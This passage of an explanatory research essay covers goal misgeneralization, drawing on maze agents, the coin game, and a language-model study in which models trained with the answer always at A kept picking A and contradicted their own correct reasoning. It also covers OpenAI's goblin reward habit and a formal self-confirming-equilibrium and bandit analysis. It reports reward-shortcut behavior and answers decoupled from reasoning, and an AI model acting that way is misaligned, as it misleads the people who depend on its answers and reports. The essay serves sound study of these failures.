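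These cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen in quite different systems. They provide little evidence of how often it happens, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it, for example by always putting the coin at the end during training. Measuring how common the failure is would require varying many features that training held fixed and counting how many the agent had come to depend on.

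### A hundred training histories

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, is a step toward a more systematic approach. Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one object only, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second, for 108 training histories. Further agents, whose mazes also contained a worthless distractor object, bring the total to 298. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, running each pair 100 times. The objects included a color and two shapes that had never been part of any goal.

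The agents' preferences in these tests were fairly orderly, even though nothing in training had required them to prefer one unfamiliar object to another. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This supports describing such agents as having goals, even in settings very different from their training.

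Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did, although the earlier agent chose the yellow gem for its color. There were also exceptions within the study. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. Which proxy an agent picks up therefore seems to depend on how easily its network can tell particular features apart, rather than on a general rule about shape and color.

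Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. This may be because the mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so the agent never lost reward for preferring blue diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already pursued a red object of another shape could succeed on red crosses by going for red, and it ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

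Brown and Young then predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their model tracks ten numbers, one for each shape or color, through a simulation of the training. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing. A version that used only the last training goal did worse, at 0.204, while one that was given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153. So an agent's training history matters a good deal for what it will pursue, but the order of the goals adds only a little, at least with two stages.

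The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained only one agent per history. It also measures something broader than goal misgeneralization. For an agent with one training goal, 253 of the 276 pairs don't include that goal, so they have no intended choice for the agent to get wrong. It is still unknown how often trained systems pursue a goal that their designers would reject.

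### A language model that always picks A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the clearest recent test on language models, reported in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while the other version had the same questions with shuffled options. In both versions, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

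Many of the models trained with the correct answer always at A kept choosing A. Llama 3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, chose it 94 percent of the time and answered 31 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 82 percent otherwise. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from Alibaba, chose A 99 percent of the time and scored 26 percent, about chance. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, although always choosing A would also have earned them full reward in training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B usually chose A while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B mostly solved the problems.

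To check whether a low score meant that a model had lost its mathematical ability, Mishra and colleagues read the reasoning each model wrote before its answer. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that two juice boxes differed in price by 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A. The researchers counted such cases in two ways. A strict check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the right answer.

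| Model | Correct reasoning but wrong option, after shuffled training (judge) | The same, after training with the answer always at A (judge) | The same, after training with the answer always at A (strict check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 16% |

The two counts are far apart for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact rates are uncertain. Both counts rise steeply for the three models in the table that could solve the problems but still took the shortcut. Those models show the capability that Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. The smallest model shows no such rise, and its failures may be ordinary incompetence.

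It is less clear that "choose A" counts as a goal. A policy that gives the same letter every time is a fixed routine, so the agent-or-device test might well classify it as a device. Shah and colleagues say that their own examples should involve a non-trivial task that the system does well, and choosing A hardly qualifies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* distinguishes a shortcut policy from a shortcut reward function, and reserves the term goal misgeneralization for emphasizing the second. By that standard, the model may have learned only a shortcut policy. The reward in this experiment fits the definition of goal misgeneralization more closely than the behavior does.

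The training procedure may also have encouraged the habit. In the first stage, the models gave a letter with no reasoning, and in the second, they gave the letter before the reasoning. They reasoned before answering only in the third stage. By then, a model could have been choosing A for a long time without doing a calculation first.

The tendency to choose A carried over to other material. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The result shows that a harmless-looking regularity in mathematics questions can determine the answer to an unrelated question. It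 isn't evidence that the model favors violence, because the content of the options had no visible effect on the choice.

Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some of the models. Qwen2.5-3B almost entirely stopped contradicting its reasoning, which suggests that it had never lost the ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered less well. Two of its three training runs still chose A on about 84 percent of the biology and logic questions, and the model still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that option came first. A developer who checked only the mathematics score could conclude too early that the problem was gone.

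### Cases from models in use

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to establish that the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They suspected that its training had consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "be helpful but harmless" lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the model did what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

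OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odder case in more detail. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it turned out to favor answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, the mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, to which the Nerdy reward did not apply. This spread looks like goal misgeneralization, but the original habit does not, because nobody had intended to reward goblins.

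The habit also appeared in GPT-5.5, a later model that never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI searched the example answers used to fine-tune that model and found many mentions of goblins. It explains this as a loop in which a model picks up a verbal habit from the reward, some of its answers become training examples, and further training on them strengthens the habit. The coin agent did not influence its own training in this way.

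## How can goal misgeneralization be written as a self-confirming equilibrium?

The urn bettor doesn't know what the urn contains. Similarly, an agent in training doesn't know its reward function, the rule that fixes how much reward each action brings in each situation. It receives rewards one at a time but never sees the rule itself. The definitions of self-confirming equilibrium and goal misgeneralization can be joined by treating this rule as the unknown. This construction is not a published theorem. Xu and colleagues use a different mapping, in which the system's objective is given and the unknown is how the world responds to the system's actions.

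### The reward function as the unknown

Let $r^*$ be the true reward function, and let $\mathcal R$ be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, including $r^*$. Assume that the learner knows how its environment works, such as how far it can jump. Any mistake it makes must then be about the reward function, not a lack of skill.

A policy $\pi$ leads the learner into some training situations and not others. In the long run, the learner finds out what each action it takes there pays. This evidence cannot separate $r^*$ from any other reward function that gives the same amounts in the same places. The confirmed set is therefore

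$$C(\pi) = \{r \in \mathcal R : r(s,a) = r^*(s,a) \text{ whenever } \pi \text{ reaches } s \text{ in training and takes } a\}.$$

Write $J(\pi, r)$ for the average total reward that $\pi$ would earn in training if $r$ were the reward function. A policy $\pi$ and a belief $\mu$ form a self-confirming equilibrium if

$$\mu\big(C(\pi)\big) = 1 \qquad \text{(confirmed belief)}$$

$$\sum_{r} \mu(r)\, J(\pi, r) \ \ge\ \sum_{r} \mu(r)\, J(\pi', r) \ \text{ for every policy } \pi' \qquad \text{(subjective best reply)}$$

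These are the bettor's two conditions, with a policy in place of a bet and a reward function in place of the urn's contents. They don't cover deployment, because the economic theory assumes that the learner's circumstances never change. Goal misgeneralization also requires the learner to carry its belief into deployment, act on it there, and meet situations where the reward functions in the confirmed set differ. The best action according to $\mu$ may then be a poor one according to $r^*$.

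This makes the coin agent different from the bettor, who loses money in every round by staying on green. The coin agent does as well as possible in training, and its false belief doesn't reduce its reward until the levels change.

### The coin and the wall

Suppose the learner considers two reward functions, "reaching the wall gives 10 points" and "reaching the coin gives 10 points". The second is true, but the learner assigns the first a probability of 0.8, perhaps because its network detects walls more easily than coins. In training, the coin is always next to the wall, so every successful run earns 10 points, as both hypotheses predict. Bayesian updating multiplies the odds by one each time, so after a million runs they are still four to one in favor of the wall.

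Suppose the learner now faces a test level where the coin is down a side passage and there is time to reach either the coin or the wall, but not both. Under the learner's beliefs, the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the wall and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the coin. It goes to the wall and gets no reward, when the coin would have given it 10. It would have made the same choice with any probability above one half for the wall.

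One such level during training would have corrected the learner's belief. The learner would still have gone to the wall, but it would have received no reward there. That is impossible if reaching the wall is what earns the reward, so its belief in the coin would have risen to 1. Going to the coin would have been just as conclusive, so even a learner that never experiments would have discovered its mistake. If the game gave the wrong reward one time in ten, a single unrewarded run to the wall would still have reversed the odds to nine to four in favor of the coin. In deployment, the learner learns nothing from the same level if it no longer receives rewards or no longer updates on them.

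An observer could not tell from these choices that the learner was uncertain. A learner convinced that the wall is worth 8 points and the coin 2 would make the same choices, as long as neither learned anything new. Those values also add up to the 10 points received in every successful training run, because the learner reaches the wall and the coin together. An uncertain learner's behavioral goal can therefore be a blend of its hypotheses, even though the learner does not consider that blend a possible rule.

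### A definition that compares behavior

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) present a similar idea in *CoinRun*, a paper that tries to fix the coin agent. They define goal misgeneralization using a second reward function, $R'$. In the training levels, the agent's policy is roughly optimal for both $R'$ and the true reward $R$. In the test levels, it is still roughly optimal for $R'$ but no longer for $R$.

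This definition compares reward functions by the behavior they make optimal, whereas the confirmed set compares them by the rewards they predict. "The wall gives 5" satisfies the definition because it also makes running to the wall the best policy, but it is not in the confirmed set because the first reward of 10 refutes it. "The coin gives 10 and the bottom of the pit gives 50" is in the confirmed set of an agent that never enters the pit, but it does not satisfy the definition because running to the wall is no longer the best policy.

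Because of this difference, the construction covers the experiments with the coin and with the cheese that was always in the corner of the maze, but not the one with the agent that hoarded keys. A reward for keys would have called for much the same behavior in training, as the definition in *CoinRun* requires. But the agent picked up many keys in training and got no reward for any of them, so a belief that keys are rewarded could not be confirmed.

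### Who is the learner?

The construction leaves open who or what holds the belief. There are three candidates.

| Learner | Belief | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with an explicit reward model | Probabilities for different reward functions | The moves it makes | The rewards it receives |
| The training process | The weight it gives to different policies, which at first reflects its built-in biases | Running the current policy | The rewards from those runs |
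| The developer | An opinion about which goal the trained agent pursues | Choosing tests and deciding whether to deploy | Test results |

An agent with an explicit reward model fits the construction exactly, and researchers have built such agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes a robot that treats its designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants. She tested the robot only on grass and dirt, so the tests could not show whether she minded it driving through lava. The paper proposes that the robot treat two reward functions as equally likely if they would have produced similar behavior in training. The robot then takes the cautious route around the lava. In the coin game, the same rule would change the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each, and the wall and the coin would each be worth 5. Caution would not help the learner choose between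 them, because no option has a high reward under both hypotheses.

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that forms its own hypotheses about the reward. Given images from 50 test levels, without rewards, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65 percent of test levels. When a human picked the correct function by choosing between two pictures, the figure rose to 72 percent. That choice gave the agent the same information as a level with the coin away from the right-hand end.

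The ordinary coin agent does not behave like this. In the same tests, it got the coin 59 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a program that moved right and jumped at random. In one level it reached the wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it. A learner that assigned even a 0.2 probability to the coin being the goal would have turned back, since it had nothing more to gain at the wall.

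Other evidence suggests that ordinary agents don't act on beliefs of this kind. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) work out how an ideal learner would behave after limited training. It would assign probabilities to all the environments that fit its training evidence and choose the policy that does best on average across them. They also trained a standard agent to label pictures of clothing. It could guess as many times as it needed, with a penalty for each wrong guess. On new pictures, the agent either got the label right at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. An agent that ruled out each wrong answer did equally well in training and better on new pictures. The sphere agent similarly kept following its partner despite repeated penalties. In both cases, an agent that held a belief and revised it would have changed its behavior.

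**The training process.** The second candidate does revise something in response to rewards, although it is not obvious that this amounts to a belief. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer an idealized version in which it does. After $n$ runs, a setting $w$ of the network's parameters has the weight

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-n\,G_n(w)}\,\phi(w),$$

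where $\phi(w)$ is its weight before training and $G_n(w)$ is its estimated regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible reward. The data $D_n$ consist of runs together with the parameters that produced them, so the formula takes into account that the learner generates its own evidence. If two settings have the same regret in training, the ratio of their weights never changes. This is the counterpart of the odds that stay at four to one.

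The weights correspond only loosely to beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium, because they apply to policies and no reward function appears among the hypotheses. Many different network settings can also produce nearly the same policy, so the total weight of each group of settings matters. According to the theory, when two groups both have zero regret, the simpler one gains weight as training continues, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of runs, $n$. If their complexity scores differ by 1, going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 multiplies the odds in favor of the simpler group by about 100, even though no run has distinguished between them. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a confirmed belief would not change. If running right is simpler than finding coins, more training on the same levels would further entrench the wrong goal.

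A misgeneralized goal can also persist in training despite evidence that would settle the question for the Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese on a grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. Even so, the agent went through a stage of heading for the corner region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, before it learned to go straight to the cheese. They explain such stages as a trade-off in which training favors a simpler policy despite some regret. Similarly, in the coin experiments, including a small share of levels with a moved coin greatly reduced the failure but didn't end it, whereas the learner with two hypotheses needed only one such level to settle the question.

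A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. Trained agents may not, which is another difficulty. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, swapping the two training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a color or shape, though some of this may be because the agents gathered different experience along the way. It is also hard to say what single belief the coin agent would hold, because its actor and critic learned different proxies.

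A developer has beliefs and can choose what to test. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that the agent pursues coins, and tests it on new levels with the coin at the end. A perfect score is equally likely whether the agent pursues coins or runs to the wall at the end of the level, so the developer should still be 90 percent sure afterwards. More generally, *Position* (2026), a paper on how to test AI agents, says that a measure of performance fails to identify a property if two policies can have the same score but differ in that property. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls two hypotheses about a system behaviorally equivalent under a set of tests if they predict the same results with the same probabilities, and notes that they may still make different predictions outside those tests.

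The developer resembles the diner more closely than the other two candidates do, because the developer could have moved the coin all along. But the developer's false belief explains only why nobody noticed the failure, not why the agent learned to run to the wall. The equilibrium may also be short-lived, because once the agent is in use, the developer can learn of its failures, and then the belief is no longer confirmed. The equilibrium lasts only if deployment looks like the tests or nobody reports the failures.

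### Working out a goal from behavior

A developer who tries to infer an agent's goal from its behavior is doing inverse reinforcement learning. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) defines $K(E, \pi)$ as the set of reward functions for which policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $E$. This set usually has many members. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps a square $y$ on the way is rewarding too. An experimenter can find out by adding walls, for instance to make the route to $x$ long and the route to $y$ short. Each new environment $E'$ rules out the reward functions that are not in $K(E', \pi')$, where $\pi'$ is the agent's policy in $E'$.

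Amin and Singh separate this kind of ambiguity, which they call experimental, from a harmless kind, which they call representational. Representational ambiguity arises because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes what an agent should do, so no experiment can detect the change. Experimental ambiguity matters, but the right experiments can remove it. In simulations on a 10-by-10 maze, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from a single environment was off by more than 5 for some square. Choosing several environments in turn gave better estimates. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. Observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant.

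More data of the same kind cannot replace a different environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions may fit even infinite data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this need not cause trouble, since all the remaining reward functions might lead to the same outcome in a given use. In the construction, this happens when deployment never reveals a disagreement that matters.

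Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization to experimental ambiguity, which can cause it when an agent doesn't encounter situations that separate the two goals until test time. However, the agent receives rewards, while the developer in this problem sees only behavior. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the developer can't rule it out by observing behavior, but the agent can rule it out the first time it receives a nonzero reward. The agent's confirmed set and the developer's set $K(E, \pi)$ can therefore have different members even when both include the coin and the wall.

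### What the equilibrium adds

No behavior in training could have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall, so "several goals fit the data" describes the coin game just as well as an equilibrium does. The equilibrium concept becomes useful when the learner's behavior affects which data it sees. In inverse reinforcement learning, the experimenter picks the environments, whereas in this construction the confirmed set $C(\pi)$ depends on the policy, which the learner picks because of the same belief that the data are supposed to test.

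A small change to the coin game shows the difference. Suppose every training level has a coin at the wall and a second coin in a side tunnel, and a run ends when the learner reaches either one. Enemies guard the main route, so the learner reaches the wall only 70 percent of the time, but it could reach the tunnel coin 90 percent of the time. It still gives "the wall pays 10" a probability of 0.8. The main route is worth 7 under both hypotheses. The tunnel has a coin but no such wall, so the learner values it at only 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8. The learner therefore always takes the main route, gets the reward as often as it expected, and never revises its beliefs, even though the tunnel is actually worth 9.

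Here the training levels contain the evidence, but the learner's own choices keep it from seeing that evidence. It loses 2 points per run on average, as the urn bettor loses by staying on green, and it will also fail in deployment if coins appear away from walls. One rewarded trip down the tunnel would correct it. In the original coin game, someone would have to change the levels to correct the learner.

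Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that a learner can remain mistaken even when it keeps adjusting its behavior. In one example, a firm wants to learn how advertising affects sales. Sales equal a fixed amount, plus an effect proportional to the advertising budget, plus noise. The firm doesn't know the fixed amount or the strength of the effect, but it starts out treating every combination of the two as possible and updates its beliefs correctly. To learn both numbers, it needs data from different budgets. But as the firm becomes more certain, it changes its budget less, so it learns less from new data about the effect of advertising. Kaji and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the firm has no chance of learning both numbers exactly. The main condition is that the budget responds smoothly to the firm's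 beliefs, including changes in belief that sales at the current budget could not test.

The result depends on the firm choosing its own budgets, since it would learn both numbers if someone else varied the budgets enough. Kaji and colleagues say the result also applies to automated systems, including AI agents that make a recurring decision by maximizing the immediate payoff. But their learner has only two unknowns and updates by Bayes' rule, so the theorem does not carry over directly to a neural network in training.

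## Could the learner have discovered its error by exploring?

In the version of the coin game with a second coin in a side tunnel, the learner could have corrected itself on any training run by going down the tunnel, so its error was untested by choice. The error in the original game was untestable in training because every level had its only coin at the wall, and nothing the learner did in those levels could have revealed it.

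The confirmed set $C(\pi)$ from the construction makes the distinction exact. It contains the reward functions that policy $\pi$ can never rule out. The reward functions that no policy at all can rule out in training are those that belong to every confirmed set:

$$U = \bigcap_{\pi} C(\pi).$$

A learner following $\pi$ could rule out a false reward function in $C(\pi)$ by switching to some other policy, unless the function is also in $U$, which means no policy would rule it out. In the original game, "the wall gives a reward of 10" is in $U$. In the tunnel version, it is in $C(\pi)$ for the policy of always taking the main route, but it is not in $U$, because going down the tunnel would show that it is false.

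Economists developed self-confirming equilibrium to model errors that go untested because of the agent's own choices. The diner could have gone back to the restaurant, the urn bettor could have named black, and the government could have planned zero inflation. Each instead acted on a false belief in a way that hid the evidence against it. By contrast, the learner's choices hide no evidence about a belief in $U$.

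### When a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy learner always takes the action it currently estimates to be best and never acts in order to learn. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when such a learner ends up with the best action and when it can get stuck on a worse one. They study it in a bandit problem, a standard model of repeated choice in which the learner picks one of $K$ actions each round and receives that action's average payoff plus random noise.

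A reward function $f$ gives an average payoff for every action. The learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions, and the true one, $f^*$, is on it. It starts with some warm-up samples. In each later round, it finds the candidate that best fits all the rewards so far and takes the action with the highest average payoff under that candidate.

The learner can get stuck if the list contains a decoy. This is a false reward function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best action, $a_{\text{dec}}$, is in truth inferior but pays exactly what the decoy predicts:

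$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action. A learner that is certain of the decoy is in a self-confirming equilibrium, although Slivkins and colleagues do not use the term. Its belief correctly predicts the rewards it gets, and its action is a best reply to that belief. In the urn example, an urn with 35 green, 28 black and 27 yellow balls is a decoy. It makes green the best bet, and it predicts correctly how often green wins.

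A problem is self-identifiable if the exact average payoff of any inferior action, together with the list of candidates, is enough to show that the action is inferior. This holds exactly when the problem has no decoy. If the learner knows an inferior action's average payoff but cannot tell that the action is inferior, then some candidate on the list gives the action its true payoff and ranks it best, and that candidate is a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, knowing the average payoff of $a_{\text{dec}}$ cannot show that it is inferior, because the decoy gives the action its true payoff and ranks it best.

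Suppose actions A and B have average payoffs of 0.5 and 0.8, and the only other candidate puts them at 0.5 and 0.2. This candidate is a decoy because it ranks A above B and is correct about A's payoff.

A greedy learner has about a 64 percent chance of eventually getting stuck on this decoy if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper, and the learner starts with one sample of each action. Only samples of B can separate the two candidates, so the learner believes the decoy whenever its average for B is below 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. The first sample of B is that low 38 percent of the time. The learner then takes A forever, because samples of A never change its average for B. If the first sample is higher, the learner takes B, but later low samples can still bring the average below 0.5, and then it switches to A permanently. Once stuck, it loses 0.3 per round. Reducing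 the noise's standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the chance of getting stuck to about 0.1 percent.

If the learner knows that the two payoffs add up to 1.3, it can rule out the decoy, whose payoffs add up to 0.7. It might still wrongly believe that A pays 0.8 and B pays 0.5. But it would then take A, find that A pays only 0.5 on average, and work out that B must pay 0.8.

### The theorem and why it holds

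Slivkins and colleagues measure success by regret, $R(t)$, which is how much the learner has lost by round $t$ compared with always taking the best action. If the problem has no decoy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t).$$

Here $T_0$ is the number of warm-up rounds, and the gap $\Gamma$ is the smallest nonzero difference between an action's true payoff and its payoff under another candidate. The logarithm grows very slowly, only doubling between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

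If there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one sample of each action, the learner has some probability $p > 0$ of taking $a_{\text{dec}}$ in every later round. Its expected regret is then at least

$$(t - T_0)\; p\; \big(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big),$$

which becomes about a thousand times larger between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000.

The proof of the first part shows that the learner cannot take an inferior action too many times. After enough samples, the action's average reward is very probably within $\Gamma/2$ of its true value. Any candidate that assigns the action the wrong reward then fits the data worse than the true reward function does, so the learner's best-fitting candidate must assign it the correct reward. Since there is no decoy, every candidate that does so also assigns a higher reward to some other action, and the learner takes another action.

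The second part requires two unlucky events. First, the warm-up samples of all the other actions must be close to the decoy's predictions. Second, the running average for $a_{\text{dec}}$ must stay close to its true value in every later round. This average is most likely to stray in the early rounds, because it settles down as samples accumulate. The two events are independent because they involve different actions. Each has a positive probability, so both happen with positive probability, and then the decoy fits best forever.

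The probability that a greedy learner fails can be extremely small. The paper's general lower bound on it shrinks exponentially as the gap between candidates narrows, so the theorem does not show that greedy learners usually fail, only that they can in most of the standard problems Slivkins and colleagues examine. One of these is the linear bandit, where an action's payoff is a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights, and almost every linear bandit problem has a decoy.

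Where greedy learning succeeds, its success also owes little to greedy choice in particular. Slivkins and colleagues prove that when there are no decoys, any algorithm does well if it avoids actions that its data have already shown to be inferior.

The theorem extends to reinforcement learning over whole episodes, with policies in place of actions. A decoy must match the true model in everything the learner observes while following the decoy's best policy. "The wall pays 10" is a decoy in the tunnel version of the coin game. Its best policy is to take the main route, which earns the predicted reward but less than the tunnel would.

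In the original coin game, running to the wall is the best policy in training, so the hypothesis that the wall gives a reward of 10 is not a decoy. If the coin and the wall are the only two hypotheses, the game is self-identifiable and the coin agent counts as a success under the theorem. Regret measures what the learner loses in the situations where it learns, and the coin agent loses nothing there. The theorem is therefore about errors that the learner's own choices leave untested. A learner can satisfy it and still fail on the first level where the coin is somewhere else.

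### Varied situations can do the work of exploring

A learner that never experiments may still see enough to discover its error if its circumstances change. Slivkins and colleagues study this with contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a randomly chosen situation before each decision. In the linear version, the payoff is a weighted sum of features of the situation and the action, with unknown weights. If the features of every action vary in enough different ways, and do so independently of the other actions' features, no decoy exists, because any policy gives the learner enough independent equations to solve for all the weights. Even small variations around a single situation are enough, though learning from them may be slow.

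The coin game can be written in this form. Suppose the learner thinks that the reward at the end of a run is

$$\theta_{\text{coin}} \times [\text{coin there}] + \theta_{\text{wall}} \times [\text{wall there}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it is not. When the coin is always at the wall, both brackets are 1 in every successful run, and the learner discovers only that the two weights add up to 10. If the coin is sometimes elsewhere, some runs end at the wall without a coin and pay nothing. The learner then knows that the wall is worth 0 and the coin 10, although it only ever did what looked best.

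This fits the coin experiments. Varying the obstacles and enemies did not prevent the failure, but moving the coin in a few levels greatly reduced it.

Varied levels do not always help. In another linear example in the paper, one action depends on a feature that no other action involves. The true weight on this feature is 1, but the learner believes it is −1 and so never takes the action. The learner cannot correct this belief from the other actions, however much their features vary.

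Decoys are also common if the learner knows only that similar actions in similar situations have similar payoffs, because it can then infer little from one payoff about very different actions or situations. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that a greedy learner seems to need both varied situations and a problem structure that allows precise inferences about untried actions. Nobody has shown that neural networks in training meet the second condition, so the linear result is a reason to vary training levels but does not guarantee that doing so will work.

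### Agents whose own success hides the evidence

The researchers created the misleading regularity in the coin game, but *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows that an agent can create one by itself. The agent in that paper sees a green or purple signal once, at the start of a small maze, and must go to the goal of the same color at the far end. It is able to remember the signal.

A trained agent takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. As long as the two routes do not overlap, it can work out the right goal from its location, so it can safely forget the signal. To test whether agents had forgotten it, the researchers added a patch of ice that made them slide from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from runs of the current policy, could then no longer pick the right goal. Nothing had prevented them from crossing between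 the routes in training, but their policy had stopped doing so.

The agents' scores on the icy maze first rose during training and fell only after they had settled on fixed routes. This suggests that they had once used the signal and later lost the ability. This differs from the economic model, in which the diner never had the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. Unlike a Bayesian learner, a neural network can forget what it has learned once its recent experience no longer depends on that knowledge.

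Experience from outside the fixed routes prevented the loss. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, kept working on the ice when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000. With the smaller store, having the agent keep taking random actions 10 percent of the time prevented the loss. For PPO, replacing 20 percent of the agent's actions with random ones prevented it.

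Random actions did not always help. In another maze, the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other, and it learned to act as if it had the key whenever it was near the door. Presumably, a few random steps rarely take an agent to the door without the key. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists several other studies that report evidence of it.

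These failures are borderline cases of goal misgeneralization. An agent that has forgotten the signal lacks the information it needs to reach the right goal, so its failure may be one of capability.

### Exploring can help with places the learner cannot reach

The two kinds of untested belief are not cleanly separated, because a learner may apply one rule in many places. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) found that exploration can improve behavior even in unreachable situations, which are those that no policy has a chance of encountering in training.

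In the simplest example, an agent has to reach the center of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background color and starting point. Along the best routes, each color always goes with the same direction, so the agent can find its way by color alone. An agent trained with PPO solved all four levels but failed on a level with a white background. Another agent, which began each run by exploring, had never seen a white background either but did much better there, because exploring had taken it to places where the same colors required different directions.

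The agent could not test what to do on white during training, but it could test the rule "go by the color", which gave wrong answers in places it could reach. Exploration can therefore correct a mistake about unreachable situations if the mistake comes from a rule that also fails somewhere the agent can reach. In the original coin game, the rule "the reward is at the wall" never fails anywhere the agent can reach, so exploring would not have exposed the error.

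More exploration does not always improve learning. Weltevrede and colleagues also trained agents on 200 levels of a game with four connected rooms and tested them on 200 unreachable levels. Agents that explored throughout training saw more of the reachable situations than agents that explored only at the start of each run, but they did worse on the new levels. They also estimated less accurately how much reward would follow from each situation. An agent that visits a situation briefly and then explores elsewhere may not learn how much reward it leads to.

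### Verdicts on the documented cases

In most of the documented cases, the agent could not have discovered its error by exploring during training. The table describes each agent as if it held a belief, and its judgments are inferences from the published descriptions of the experiments.

| Case | Untested belief | Who could have tested it | Would more exploration in training have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
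| Coin always at the end of the level | The end of the level pays | The developer, by moving the coin | No |
| Cheese always in the corner of the maze | The corner pays | The developer, by moving the cheese | No |
| Yellow line as the only target | Yellow things pay | The developer, by adding objects that share only the color or only the shape | No |
| Sphere agent with a reliable partner | The partner is always right | The developer, by adding unreliable partners | No |
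| Language model with the answer always at A | Option A is correct | The developer, by shuffling the options | No |
| Sums with exactly two unknowns | Every sum calls for a question | The person who wrote the examples | No |
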